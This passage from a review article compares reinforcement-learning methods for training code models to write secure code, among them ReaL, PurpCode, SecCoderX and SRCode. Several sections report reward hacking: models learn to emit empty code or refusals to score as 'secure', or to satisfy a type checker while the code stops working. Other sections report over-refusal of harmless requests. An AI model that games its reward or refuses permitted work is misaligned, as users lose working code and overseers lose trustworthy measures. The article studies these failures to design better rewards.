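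| PPO-continue | 60% | 5% | 100% | 0.41 | 0.48 |

PPO-continue wrote valid Python for 12 of the 20 tasks, compared with nine for the fine-tuned model. Its 5% success rate means that it passed at least one test on one task. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The other two PPO variants wrote valid code less often than the fine-tuned model, so PPO did not consistently help. PPO-continue also had an extra phase of training, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to partial credit.

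The reported averages do not match the reward formula. Since every program was clean, the security term alone contributes 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.40. The fine-tuned model's reported average is also 0.40, which leaves nothing for function, even though nine of its programs were valid Python and should each have received an R_func of at least 0.2. Its average R_func should therefore be at least 0.09, and its average R at least 0.45. The other three averages are also too low, by more than rounding can explain.

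The figures would fit if the averages were based on the plain share of tests passed instead of partial credit. Three of the models passed no tests, which would give exactly 0.40, and PPO-continue's one partial success could account for the extra 0.01. Sijwali and Saha do not mention the discrepancy, so it is unclear which functional reward the averages are based on.

The experiment has no result on whether the penalty deters `eval`. The fine-tuned model, trained without any penalty, had no findings either, so PPO could not improve on it. Zero findings in 20 programs is also unsurprising for this kind of task. In the earlier trial of three open models, the clean rates were already very high:

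| Model | No findings | Valid syntax |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-6.7B | 96.3% | 83.4% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 99.5% | 48.9% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 99.7% | 20.2% |

Even at the lowest of these clean rates, 20 programs in a row would have no findings about 47% of the time. The clean rate also rises as the share of valid code falls, probably in part because Bandit cannot flag code that does not parse. The same problem affects the main experiment, where 17 of PPO-simple's 20 "clean" programs were not valid Python.

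Sijwali and Saha also ran a simple text search for suspicious patterns, which found more of them in PPO-continue's programs. They attribute the increase to the programs being longer and more varied, and they rely on Bandit for their security results.

### Why a constant penalty teaches nothing

A security reward can affect training only if it differs between programs. Suppose GRPO compares a group in which every program is clean, so each score is 0.6 × R_func + 0.4. Subtracting the group's average removes the 0.4, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor of 0.6, so the advantages are the same as with R_func alone. The result is much the same in PPO, because its value function learns to include the constant 0.4 in the expected score.

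If the functional rewards are also equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the task. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls such tasks "zero-variance prompts". DAPO drops tasks whose answers are all right or all wrong, and samples new ones until the batch is full. Adding this step to DAPO's other changes raised the model's accuracy on a 2024 maths competition from 42% to 50%. GDPO calculates a separate advantage for each reward, but this does not help if the security reward is constant. A reward that is the same for the whole group contributes nothing under GDPO either, as Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) note in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*.

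The penalty is just as useless if every program in the group calls `eval` and loses the same number of points. It works only if the model uses the risky construct in some attempts and avoids it in others.

On competitive-programming tasks, such mixed groups are rare. If findings occurred independently in 3.7% of programs, the highest rate in Sijwali and Saha's trial, about 14% of groups of four would contain at least one. At the lowest rate, 0.3%, about 1% would. The real figures are probably lower, because findings tend to cluster in the few tasks that are prone to them. Many of those findings may also be unrelated to `eval`.

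RiskyPy is close to the opposite extreme. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues measured clean rates of 9.9% and 5.0% with Bandit. At those rates, the same rough calculation suggests that about 34% and 19% of groups of four would contain both clean and flagged programs. In nearly all the other groups, every program would have a finding, so a reward that checked only for the presence of findings would be constant, though one based on severity could still vary. With 16 programs per group, the shares of mixed groups would rise to about 81% and 56%.

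Robeyns and Aitchison found that standard collections such as APPS and HumanEval consist mostly of self-contained algorithmic problems, which do not show whether a model handles passwords or starts other programs safely. For training, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro write new problems, each with starter code, a reference solution and tests, and used 200 of them. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues cite other projects that generate security-sensitive training tasks.

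Sijwali and Saha acknowledge most of these limits and describe their experiment as a pilot. They list three comparisons that are still missing:

- partial credit against a functional reward that is either 0 or 1;
- partial credit with the security term and without it;
- the security term combined with a functional reward that is either 0 or 1.

They also plan to use at least a few hundred tasks, report statistical uncertainty, add other analysers and show at least one case in which the penalty prevents a risky shortcut. Training with and without the security term is the most direct test of whether the penalty deters `eval`. But on tasks where the analysers almost never flag anything, both versions would receive nearly the same training signal, so the comparison also needs tasks on which the model sometimes uses `eval`.

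## Training with unit tests and an analyser together

Yao and colleagues trained the same model with and without a security reward on tasks that often lead to vulnerable code, a comparison that SecureCodeRL lacks. Their method, ReaL, scores each program with unit tests and with an analyser they built themselves. All the ReaL results come from one family of open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, at 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

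### ReaL's detector

The analyser, which Yao and colleagues call a vulnerability detector, uses taint analysis. It covers 18 CWE categories, including eval injection (CWE-95), code injection in general (CWE-94) and command injection (CWE-77, the parent category of CWE-78).

The detector first converts the program to static single assignment form, which gives a variable a new name each time the program assigns it a value. Take this version of the directory listing:

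```python
folder = request.args["folder"]
folder = "reports"
subprocess.run("ls -l " + folder, shell=True)
```

The first `folder` becomes `folder_1`, which holds text from a web request, and the second becomes `folder_2`, which holds fixed text. Only `folder_2` reaches the shell, so no path leads from the request to the command. Bandit would still report this shell call at high severity.

The detector is less precise about functions. If one part of a program passes a fixed string to a helper function and another part passes it text from a user, the detector does not distinguish between the two calls. Yao and colleagues consider this sufficient for generated programs, which are usually short and self-contained. They also prioritise catching every flaw over avoiding false alarms, and the detector uses cautious rules of thumb to decide what counts as sanitisation. They wanted to steer the model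 towards code that is easy to reason about.

Some of the 18 categories cover missing safeguards, and it is less obvious how tracing data would reveal these. Yao and colleagues explain the analysis in detail only for SQL injection.

### How ReaL scores a program

The security reward is 1 if the detector finds nothing and 0 otherwise. The functional reward is the share of unit tests passed. ReaL averages the two, but a program that does not run gets −1. If the detector treats the user's expression as untrusted, different calculators would score as follows:

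| Program | Security | Tests passed | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks the tree | 1 | 100% | 1.0 |
| Uses `eval` | 0 | 100% | 0.5 |
| Uses no `eval`, fails every test | 1 | 0% | 0.5 |
| Uses `eval`, fails every test | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Has a syntax error | – | – | −1 |

The working `eval` calculator and the secure but useless one get the same score. Only a program that passes the detector and at least some of the tests can score above 0.5. Because the security reward is all or nothing, a program with three flaws earns no extra reward when the model fixes two of them, whereas it would earn a little under Robeyns and Aitchison's formula.

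### Rewarding tests, the detector or both

Yao and colleagues used two sets of security tasks. SafeSQL consists of database tasks that invite SQL injection, with 339 for training and 85 for testing. GPT-4.1 developed these tasks from hand-written examples. SecCodePLT+ extends an existing collection and covers 17 CWE categories, with 655 tasks for training and 164 for testing.

Each model was trained with PPO in three ways, with the reward based on only the unit tests, only the detector's result, or both. The table gives the results for the 7B model. The joint rate is the share of programs that pass both the detector and every unit test.

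| Tasks and reward | Functional | Passes detector | Joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeSQL, before training | 64.7% | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| SafeSQL, tests only | 87.1% | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| SafeSQL, detector only | 63.5% | 100% | 63.5% |
| SafeSQL, both | 85.9% | 100% | 85.9% |
| SecCodePLT+, before training | 29.9% | 39.0% | 11.0% |
| SecCodePLT+, tests only | 78.0% | 34.8% | 28.7% |
| SecCodePLT+, detector only | 34.1% | 83.5% | 28.7% |
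| SecCodePLT+, both | 75.6% | 82.9% | 61.6% |

Rewarding only passing unit tests made the SafeSQL programs work more often, but the number that passed the vulnerability detector fell from 75 of 85 to five. This is direct evidence that test rewards can reinforce insecure coding. Comparisons between generations of commercial models could not provide such evidence.

The fall also occurred among working programs, so broken programs do not explain it. Before training, 50 of the model's 55 working programs passed the detector (91%). After training on tests alone, three of 74 did (4%). Yao and colleagues do not discuss the cause. One possibility is that building a query as a single string made it easier to get right, and the tests did not penalise this.

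The effect was much weaker on SecCodePLT+. Among the 7B model's working programs, the share that passed the detector was 37% both before and after training on tests alone. The joint rate rose because far more programs worked after training. For the smallest model, the share of working programs that passed the detector fell from 29% to 12%. Among all programs, working or not, the detector pass rate fell in all six combinations of task set and model size, by 4 to 82 percentage points.

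When training rewarded only the detector's verdict, every SafeSQL program passed the detector, but the model became no better at the tasks. With both rewards, the 7B model kept nearly all the functional gains from training on tests alone, losing one task on SafeSQL and four on SecCodePLT+. The 0.5B model lost more on SecCodePLT+, where its functional rate was 58.5% with both rewards and 73.2% with tests alone.

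Yao and colleagues also traced the 0.5B model's answers to one SafeSQL task during training with both rewards. At first, the model inserted the user's text directly into the query and joined two conditions with AND where the task required OR. It then learned to use placeholders but kept the wrong logic. Later it corrected the logic and also began converting the user's price limit to a number. The security reward levelled off before the functional one, so the model learned the easier goal, security, first and then continued to improve at the functional one.

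Because the three versions differ only in their reward, the experiment is good causal evidence for this family of models. However, it reports a single figure for each setting and does not show how much results vary between training runs. The most dramatic results are for SQL injection. SecCodePLT+ covers a wider range of flaws, but Yao and colleagues do not break its results down by category, so the effect on `eval` and shell calls is unknown.

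### Empty programs

In early experiments on tasks from CyberSecEval, Yao and colleagues rewarded a model for code quality alone, and it learned to produce trivial answers, such as empty code or comments.

An empty file always gets full marks, whereas a real solution gets them only if it has none of the flaws the detector can recognise. Once the model happens to write a few empty answers, each update makes them more likely. Yao and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

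The 7B model did not collapse in this way in the main experiment, even when only the detector's verdict counted. If the −1 penalty for programs that do not run stayed in place, it may have prevented the collapse, because a test that calls a missing function produces an error. The 0.5B model came closer to collapse on a third set of tasks, APPS+. The reward there came from MyPy, a tool that checks whether Python code uses data types consistently. After training with that reward alone, 99.8% of the model's programs passed MyPy, but only 4.4% worked, down from 19.7% before training.

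### Comparison with fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning avoids the problem of empty answers because the model learns to imitate complete, secure solutions. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on the reference solutions to their training tasks. These are the results on SecCodePLT+:

| Model and method | Functional | Passes detector | Joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, fine-tuning | 87.2% | 50.6% | 45.7% |
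| 0.5B, ReaL | 58.5% | 79.9% | 39.6% |
| 3B, fine-tuning | 89.0% | 50.6% | 45.7% |
| 3B, ReaL | 73.8% | 84.8% | 60.4% |
| 7B, fine-tuning | 86.6% | 51.2% | 46.3% |
| 7B, ReaL | 75.6% | 82.9% | 61.6% |

Fine-tuning produced more working programs than ReaL at every size and had a higher joint rate at 0.5B. Yao and colleagues attribute the 0.5B result to the model's limited capacity. This model solved only 12.8% of the tasks before training, so reinforcement learning had few good programs to reinforce. On SafeSQL, ReaL scored higher than fine-tuning on all three measures at every size. At 7B, its joint rate was 85.9%, compared with 72.9% for fine-tuning.

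Only half of the fine-tuned models' programs passed the detector, which is odd because those models had learned from solutions meant to be safe. The models may have failed to copy the safeguards, or the detector may reject many of the reference solutions, which would have prevented fine-tuning from achieving a high score. Running the detector on the reference solutions would settle this, but Yao and colleagues do not report doing so. They also did not test fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, which might have combined the strengths of both.

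ReaL did far better than four earlier methods, including SVEN and CodeGuard+. On SafeSQL, all four earlier methods lowered the 7B model's joint rate. But the comparison favours ReaL and fine-tuning, because both used training tasks from the same collections as the test tasks.

### Security tests as the reward

Each task in SafeSQL and SecCodePLT+ also comes with unit tests for security. Yao and colleagues trained a further set of models with these tests in place of the detector. The joint rates were lower in every case:

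| Model | SecCodePLT+, security tests | SecCodePLT+, detector | SafeSQL, security tests | SafeSQL, detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 13.4% | 39.6% | 38.8% | 69.4% |
| 3B | 24.4% | 60.4% | 74.1% | 84.7% |
| 7B | 31.7% | 61.6% | 76.5% | 85.9% |

This comparison favours the models trained with the detector reward, because the same detector decided which programs counted as secure. The share of programs that worked does not depend on the detector, and it was also higher with the detector reward in all six comparisons. At 7B on SecCodePLT+, for example, 75.6% of programs worked with the reward, compared with 63.4% without it. It is unclear why rewarding a model for satisfying a security detector should help it write working code.

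### Grading with the same detector

All of ReaL's security results have this limitation, since the detector that supplied the reward also graded the trained models. The test tasks were new to the models, so the models did learn general habits that pass the detector's checks, but those habits may not make the code secure. If the detector misses a dangerous construct in training, it also misses it in the final test. The 100% on SafeSQL therefore means only that the detector found no flaw in any of the 85 programs.

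The security unit tests could have provided an independent check on the main results, but Yao and colleagues used them only as an alternative reward. The results were not checked until a later retest of the detector. The damage from rewarding tests alone is less doubtful, because that training gave the model no incentive to satisfy the detector or get around it. False alarms could still make the damage look worse than it was.

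### Adding rules and reasoning

In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) trained a larger model to reason about security before answering. They started from Qwen2.5-32B, a general-purpose open model with 32 billion parameters, and repeated the main experiments with a related 14-billion-parameter model. Their goals were broader than ReaL's, because the model also had to refuse to help with cyberattacks without refusing harmless requests.

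The first stage, rule learning, is a form of supervised fine-tuning. The model receives a request and the relevant security rules, then writes eight responses, each of which analyses the request before answering it. The researchers keep one response that passes all the checks, if there is one. They then fine-tune the model on the selected responses with only a brief reminder of the guidelines, so that it learns to recall the detailed rules.

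One such rule concerns shell commands. Its "bad" example runs a fixed `ls` command with `shell=True`, and its "good" example passes an argument list. The model therefore learns to avoid `shell=True` even where it is harmless.

The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO on four kinds of request:

| Kind of request | Number | What earns the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks likely to produce vulnerable code | 78,000 | No findings from Amazon's analyser CodeGuru |
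| Ordinary programming tasks | 46,000 | Passing the unit tests |
| Questions about security | 11,000 | An appropriate answer, as judged by a language model |
| Requests for help with attacks | 8,000 | No harmful help, as judged by a language model |

CodeGuru reported only findings of medium severity or above. Starting it separately for each program was too slow, so the researchers put many programs into each scan and could check thousands in under a minute.

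PurpCode mostly rewards passing tests and avoiding analyser findings on separate tasks, whereas ReaL rewards both on the same program. With separate tasks, a model can avoid findings by writing no code, and Liu and colleagues found that the PurpCode model learned that this is always "secure". They changed the reward for security tasks to give 1 point for code with no findings, 0.8 for a refusal without code, and 0 for vulnerable code. Refusals still earned most of the reward because some requests should be refused.

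Even this reward can favour refusals. Suppose the model's code for a task is secure with probability *p*. Writing code gets an average reward of *p*, so refusing gets a higher reward whenever *p* is below 0.8. The starting model's code was secure in only about 65% of CyberSecEval tasks. The other kinds of request discourage refusals, because a model that refuses an ordinary programming task fails the tests, and one that refuses a harmless security question gets no reward either.

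In the end, needless refusals became rarer. The table follows the 32B model through both stages:

| Test | Before | After rule learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code, CyberSecEval (graded by CodeGuru) | 64.8% | 68.5% | 80.8% |
| Secure code, CodeLMSec (graded by CodeQL) | 29.2% | 71.4% | 94.8% |
| Functional and secure, CWEval (tests and CodeQL) | 40.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% |
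| Harmless requests answered, CyberSecEval | 84.4% | 62.5% | 92.7% |
| Harmless requests answered with secure code, XSCode | 86.6% | 84.6% | 93.5% |
| Programming problems solved, HumanEval+ | 83.5% | 81.1% | 83.5% |
| Programming problems solved, MBPP+ | 75.1% | 74.9% | 74.1% |

Rule learning alone made the model refuse more than a third of CyberSecEval's harmless requests, but adding reinforcement learning brought refusals below their original level. Ordinary programming ability hardly changed. On CodeLMSec, the trained model scored well above two leading commercial models of mid-2025, Claude Sonnet 4 (64.1%) and OpenAI's o4-mini (67.6%), although Sonnet 4 answered more of CyberSecEval's harmless requests (96.1%).

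The CodeLMSec result is stronger evidence than ReaL's security figures in one respect, because the analyser that graded it did not supply the reward. But CodeLMSec does not check whether the code works. On CWEval, which does, the gain was much smaller. All the published CWEval scores are multiples of four percentage points, which would fit a test of 25 tasks. If so, the 32B model's joint rate rose by just two tasks, and the 14B model's rose by one, from 48% to 52%.

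SafeCoder, an older method, improved the 14B model's secure rate but worsened its results on two other measures. The secure rate on CodeLMSec rose from 39.6% to 97.9%, almost the same as PurpCode's 98.4%. But on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the model answered only 23.2%, down from 86.8%, while PurpCode answered 96.8%. SafeCoder also lowered the model's joint rate on CWEval from 48% to 20%.

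The PurpCode experiments do not show how much the unit tests contributed, since no version was trained without them. Liu and colleagues tried reinforcement learning without the first stage, rule learning, and reported that it was ineffective because the starting model could not reason well enough about security. ReaL needed no such stage, but it did not require its models to reason about security.

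In one published example, a user asks for a program that runs snippets of code chosen by a flag. Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model, stored the snippets as fixed strings and ran them with `exec`, reasoning that this was safe because the programmer controls the strings. PurpCode-32B planned to use a sandbox and check the snippets against a list of permitted operations. Liu and colleagues criticise Qwen3 for a severe lack of security knowledge, but its argument is sound as long as the strings really are fixed.

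### What developers of leading models have published

Developers of the leading commercial models have said little publicly about whether they reward secure code in training. Their documents describe a good deal of safety training, but most of it concerns other risks.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) gives one of the more specific descriptions of how a coding model was trained. OpenAI used reinforcement learning on real programming tasks to train GPT-5-Codex to write code that resembles human work, suits reviewers' preferences, follows instructions and passes tests. The description does not mention the security of the code, though security could have entered the reward indirectly, since reviewers may well prefer secure code.

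OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) mentions safety training against harmful tasks and prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes training the model to avoid actions that destroy data. Both kinds of training concern what the model does while it works, and neither requires the finished program to resist attack. Anthropic similarly said, according to CyberScoop, that its extra safety work would make Claude Sonnet 4.5 harder for criminals to exploit and more useful for cybersecurity tasks.

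Veracode's *October 2025 GenAI Code Security Report Update* (2025) found that newer models did noticeably better at writing secure C# and Java. The company took this as a sign that developers were tuning their models for the main business languages. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 70%, while Anthropic's models of the time scored between 49% and 53%. A security reward could produce such a gap, but so could different training data or longer reasoning, and the scores alone are not enough to determine which.

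## Learned detectors and rewards for individual tokens

A rule-based analyser can penalise only the flaws it has rules for, and it penalises the whole program, including the harmless lines. Some researchers have therefore replaced the analyser with a language model trained to recognise vulnerable code. Others focus the training signal on the few tokens that make a program secure or insecure. In the three main experiments described here, researchers trained open models with 2.7 to 7 billion parameters.

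### A trained model in place of the analyser

Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) presented a method called SecCoderX in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*. They give three reasons not to use analysers as a source of reward. Analysers cover only a fixed set of weaknesses and languages. The more thorough ones, such as CodeQL, are too slow to check the thousands of programs in each training step. Many also need code that compiles, whereas a training task may ask for a single function.

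Some of these objections don't apply to Python. Bandit can scan a single Python function without compiling it, and PurpCode solved the speed problem by putting many programs into each scan. The objection about coverage is harder to answer because no general rule can find a missing ownership check.

SecCoderX uses programming tasks designed to elicit vulnerable code. Wu and colleagues based these tasks on real vulnerable functions from two public datasets. For each function, Gemini 2.5 Pro invented five or ten software projects in which similar code might appear, then wrote tasks for those projects without mentioning the flaw. This produced about 24,000 tasks in five languages, covering 24 CWE categories.

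In one example, the original C function reads a directory name from a settings file and mishandles links between files. One of the resulting tasks is to write a Python function that creates a folder inside a workspace. The function must check that the path stays inside the workspace, but the task description does not mention links, which could lead outside it.

### How accurate the reward model is

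The detector, which serves as the reward model, is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. It first learned to imitate step-by-step analyses that GPT-4.1 wrote for about 37,000 programs already labelled vulnerable or safe. It was then trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and received one point for each correct verdict. When it later scores a program, its prompt names the weakness that the task was meant to provoke.

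Wu and colleagues tested the reward model on four collections of labelled code, and the table gives the averages. The last two columns are calculated from the published precision and recall, assuming half the programs are vulnerable, an assumption that fits the published figures.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-alarm rate | Recall minus false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 61.9% | 55.7% | 57.7% | 34% | 22 points |
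| SecCoderX reward model | 59.4% | 81.2% | 67.9% | 59% | 22 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.2% | 75.9% | 66.3% | 52% | 24 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.6% | 88.4% | 65.1% | 83% | 5 points |

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is a poor guide here. If half the programs are vulnerable, a detector that flags every program has 50% precision and 100% recall, which gives an F1 of 66.7%. Wu and colleagues emphasise that their small reward model beats GPT-4.1 on F1, but it scores only about one point above that detector.

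Training raised recall by about 25 percentage points and false alarms by almost as much, so the average reward for writing safe code, which is recall minus false alarms, stayed at about 22 points. Semgrep and CodeQL achieved close to this with standard rules in Firouzi and Ghafari's study, although the programs were different.

The average also combines very different results across datasets. On PrimeVul, a collection of C and C++ functions, the reward model flagged 81% of the vulnerable functions and about 80% of the safe ones. On R2Vul, which also supplied the data for the model's last round of training, the two rates differed by about 44 percentage points. Such collections are difficult because they typically pair a vulnerable function with its patched version, and the two may differ by only a line or two.

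### Length and structure instead of unit tests

The 24,000 tasks have no unit tests, and writing good ones for so many tasks would be expensive. SecCoderX instead compares each new program with a reference, the program that the untrained policy wrote for the same task. The score is

*r* = *F* + *V* + *L* + *V* × *L* × (1 + *A*)

- *F* is 1 if the answer is correctly formatted as a code block, and 0 otherwise.
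- *V* is 2 if the reward model judges the program secure, and 0 otherwise.
- *L* depends on the number of lines. It is 1 if the program is at most 30% shorter or 50% longer than the reference, −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 otherwise.
- *A* is the similarity of the two syntax trees, from 0 to 1, ignoring the names of variables and functions.

Suppose the reference is a 20-line program that lists a directory through a shell. With made-up similarity values, three new programs would score as follows:

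| Program | *V* | *L* | *A* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the reference, still using a shell | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Same program with an argument list | 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 7.8 |
| Truncated to five lines, nothing to flag | 2 | −2 | 0.2 | −3.8 |

The argument list scores 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 × 1 × 1.9 = 7.8, and the truncated program scores 1 + 2 − 2 + 2 × (−2) × 1.2 = −3.8. Deleting the risky code therefore scores lower than keeping it, which removes the incentive to write empty programs.

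The formula works less well when a secure solution needs much more code. Suppose a ten-line program contains the `eval` calculator. Replacing it with the version that walks the tree adds at least nine lines, so *L* is −2. With a similarity of 0.9, the secure, working program scores −6.6, lower than the truncated one above, because the formula multiplies the length penalty by similarity. Replacing `eval(expression)` with `int(expression)` stops the calculator from adding but leaves the program's syntax tree unchanged once names are ignored, so the program gets the maximum score of 8 if the reward model classifies it as secure.

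### What SecCoderX changed

Wu and colleagues trained three models with GRPO and compared the results with those of two older methods, SafeCoder and ProSec. SafeCoder fine-tunes a model on secure and insecure versions of the same code, making the secure version more likely and the insecure one less likely. ProSec trains a model on synthetic pairs of programs in which one is preferred to the other.

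The main measure is the Effective Safety Rate:

ESR = (1/*N*) × Σ *f*ᵢ × *s*ᵢ

Here *N* is the number of programs, *f*ᵢ is a score between 0 and 1 for how well program *i* works, and *s*ᵢ is 1 if the program is secure and 0 if not. The metric is a joint rate with partial credit, so a secure program that passes half its tests counts as half a program.

The programs came from two test collections. CWEval has 119 tasks with unit tests for function. As *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) explains, its security tests run each program on an input crafted to trigger the flaw, so code does not fail merely because it resembles a vulnerable pattern. CyberSecEval uses a rule-based detector for security and has no unit tests for function, so Gemini 2.5 Flash graded how well each program met the task. These are the average Effective Safety Rates over both collections:

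| Model | Original | SafeCoder | ProSec | SecCoderX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 20.0% | 17.2% | 11.6% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 28.4% | 19.5% | 13.1% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32.5% | 20.2% | 20.5% | 35.8% |

SecCoderX raised the rate for all three models, by 2.0 to 3.5 percentage points. Wu and colleagues describe this as an improvement of about 10%, which is the relative gain. Both older methods lowered the rate for every model. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to ProSec at 7B, because no trained version of that model was available, so Wu and colleagues trained their own on data collected for CodeLlama.

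The detailed results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B show where the differences arose:

| Measure | Original | SafeCoder | ProSec | SecCoderX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval, secure | 61.5% | 67.9% | 69.3% | 69.4% |
| CyberSecEval, function (graded by Gemini) | 54.3% | 39.4% | 25.7% | 56.5% |
| CyberSecEval, ESR | 32.0% | 24.3% | 16.1% | 37.3% |
| CWEval, secure | 33.6% | 19.5% | 27.4% | 38.7% |
| CWEval, function (unit tests) | 60.2% | 41.3% | 48.6% | 56.1% |
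| CWEval, ESR | 32.9% | 16.0% | 25.0% | 34.3% |
| HumanEval+, problems solved | 79.9% | 62.1% | 59.5% | 82.7% |

SafeCoder and ProSec made more programs pass CyberSecEval's detector but fewer pass CWEval's attacks. This pattern is common. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) used one 31-billion-parameter model to compare 66 published techniques for improving generated code. The security techniques reduced detector findings far more often than they raised the share of code that was both functional and secure.

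Wu and colleagues say that SecCoderX improves security without compromising function. Its results on ordinary programming problems support this, but on CWEval, function fell from 60.2% to 56.1% at 7B and from 59.1% to 56.5% at 3B, though it rose slightly for CodeLlama. At 7B, the Effective Safety Rate on CWEval rose by 1.4 percentage points, or fewer than two of the 119 programs. Each model wrote only one program per task, so a difference that small could be due to chance.

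Most of the 7B model's gain came from CyberSecEval, where Gemini grades function. Wu and colleagues checked 50 of these grades by hand and found most of them correct. They also argue that Gemini's grades rank the models in much the same order as CWEval's unit tests. But after SecCoderX training, the 7B model's function score rose under Gemini's grading and fell on the unit tests. Gemini also gave its own CyberSecEval programs 95.1% for function, while its CWEval programs scored 35.3% on the unit tests. A formatting problem on CWEval or lenient grading could explain that gap.

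To find out what each term contributed, Wu and colleagues retrained the 7B model without it. These are averages over both collections:

| Version | Secure | Function | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.6% | 57.3% | 32.5% |
| Full reward | 54.0% | 56.3% | 35.8% |
| Without the security term | 48.1% | 59.7% | 33.2% |
| Without the length term | 48.3% | 57.1% | 33.5% |
| Without the syntax-tree term | 56.0% | 50.8% | 36.4% |

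Almost all the improvement in security disappeared without the reward model's verdict. This is good evidence that a detector with many false alarms can still provide a useful training signal, although each version was trained only once.

Removing the length term also eliminated most of the security gain. Functional correctness did not fall, so the model had not started writing empty programs. Wu and colleagues suggest that the length term helps by keeping the search close to the original solution, where small repairs are easier to find.

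The syntax-tree term kept more programs working but prevented some security repairs. Without it, function preservation fell by 5.5 percentage points, while the Effective Safety Rate, the paper's main measure, rose by 0.5 points.

Even the improved 7B model is far behind current commercial models. In October 2026, Kadam found that the best of these wrote code that was both functional and secure for 73% to 75% of CWEval's tasks, counting no partial credit.

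### One score for many tokens

SecCoderX still gives each program a single score, which GRPO applies equally to all its tokens. It takes comparisons across many programs for the policy to learn which tokens matter, such as those that determine whether a command is passed as a string or an argument list.

Training for functional correctness has the same problem. Kumar, Kumar and Gupta (2026), in *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation*, run a failing program alongside a correct one, find the first point where their behaviour differs, and apply the update only to the tokens responsible for that step. This raised the share of HumanEval problems solved to 82.1%, 3.1 percentage points more than GRPO, but made training take 18% longer.

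An insecure program often works correctly on ordinary inputs, so security methods need more than ordinary tests to find the code that matters for security. *SecCodePRM* (2026) uses a learned reward model that scores code step by step as the policy writes it. SRCode uses a much larger model to mark individual tokens, and localised preference optimisation finds them by comparing two versions of a program.

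### SRCode's token-level reward

*Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li and colleagues, February 2026) introduced SRCode. The researchers began with 3,289 functions from PrimeVul. The language model DeepSeek-R1 repaired the vulnerable code, and the researchers checked the repairs with CodeQL and inspected a sample by hand. The final dataset has 2,500 tasks of increasing difficulty. Supervised fine-tuning first trains the policy to detect and repair flaws, and PPO then trains it to write secure code.

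During PPO, a teacher model with 480 billion parameters, Qwen3-Coder, reads each program. It lists the tokens that belong to secure code, such as a bounds check, and decides whether the program has a vulnerability. The reward for token *j* is

*r*ⱼ = *o*ⱼ + *p*ⱼ + *g*/*n*

where *o*ⱼ comes from a separate reward model and *p*ⱼ is 0.2 if the token is on the teacher's list and 0 otherwise. The penalty *g* lies between −0.2 and 0, depending on how serious the flaws are, and *n* is the number of tokens in the program. If the teacher finds no vulnerability, the last term is 0.

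Quan and colleagues reward specific parts of a program but apply the penalty to the whole program, because a flaw often comes from something missing, such as a check, and can't be traced to a single token.

The two parts differ greatly in size. Suppose a 100-token program has a serious flaw, with *g* = −0.2, and also a sound check for which the teacher lists five tokens. Each of the 100 tokens loses 0.002, or 0.2 in total, while the five listed tokens together gain 1.0. This vulnerable program therefore earns +0.8, not counting the separate reward model's contribution. The teacher also lists tokens without their positions, so under the published formula a listed word such as `if` earns the bonus everywhere it appears in the program, even in lines unrelated to security.

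These results are for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The first column is a strict joint rate, the share of C and C++ programs that pass both the functional and the security tests.

| Training | CWEval, functional and secure | CodeLMSec, secure | CyberSecEval, secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 75.9% | 61.9% |
| Fine-tuning only | 32.7% | 85.9% | 68.8% |
| Fine-tuning and PPO, no token rewards | 30.8% | 83.9% | 66.8% |
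| Fine-tuning and PPO with token rewards | 38.5% | 88.7% | 74.8% |

Ordinary PPO made the fine-tuned model slightly worse on all three tests, but PPO with token rewards improved it. The CWEval scores are consistent with a test of 52 tasks. If so, the joint rate rose from 15 tasks to 20, and the token rewards account for four of the five additional tasks.

Training with SRCode did not lower the models' scores on ordinary programming problems. The 7B model solved 69.5% of HumanEval Pro, up from 65.9%, and its score on a second collection of problems stayed at 64.8%. The other two models' scores stayed the same or rose by up to 1.3 percentage points.

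It is less clear that the improvement comes from rewarding individual tokens, because the version without token rewards also lacked feedback from the teacher, a model almost 70 times its size. A fairer comparison would convert the teacher's assessment into one score for the whole program.

One published example shows the kind of local change that Quan and colleagues had in mind. The task was to write a C function that returns −1 when given an invalid list position. Code from the model trained with ordinary PPO checked the position but shut down the entire program if it was invalid. Code from the model trained with token rewards made the same check and returned −1.

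It is unclear whether the method applies to `eval` and shell calls, because Quan and colleagues worked mainly with C and C++, which have no built-in `eval` and where the typical flaws concern memory. In a smaller test on Python tasks, the joint rate rose from 45.0% to 54.2%.

### Localised preference optimisation

Preference optimisation trains a model on fixed pairs of answers, one preferred to the other, so it needs neither a detector nor a reward during training. Saqib, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) adapted this approach to code security in *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, presented at ACL, a leading conference on language processing.

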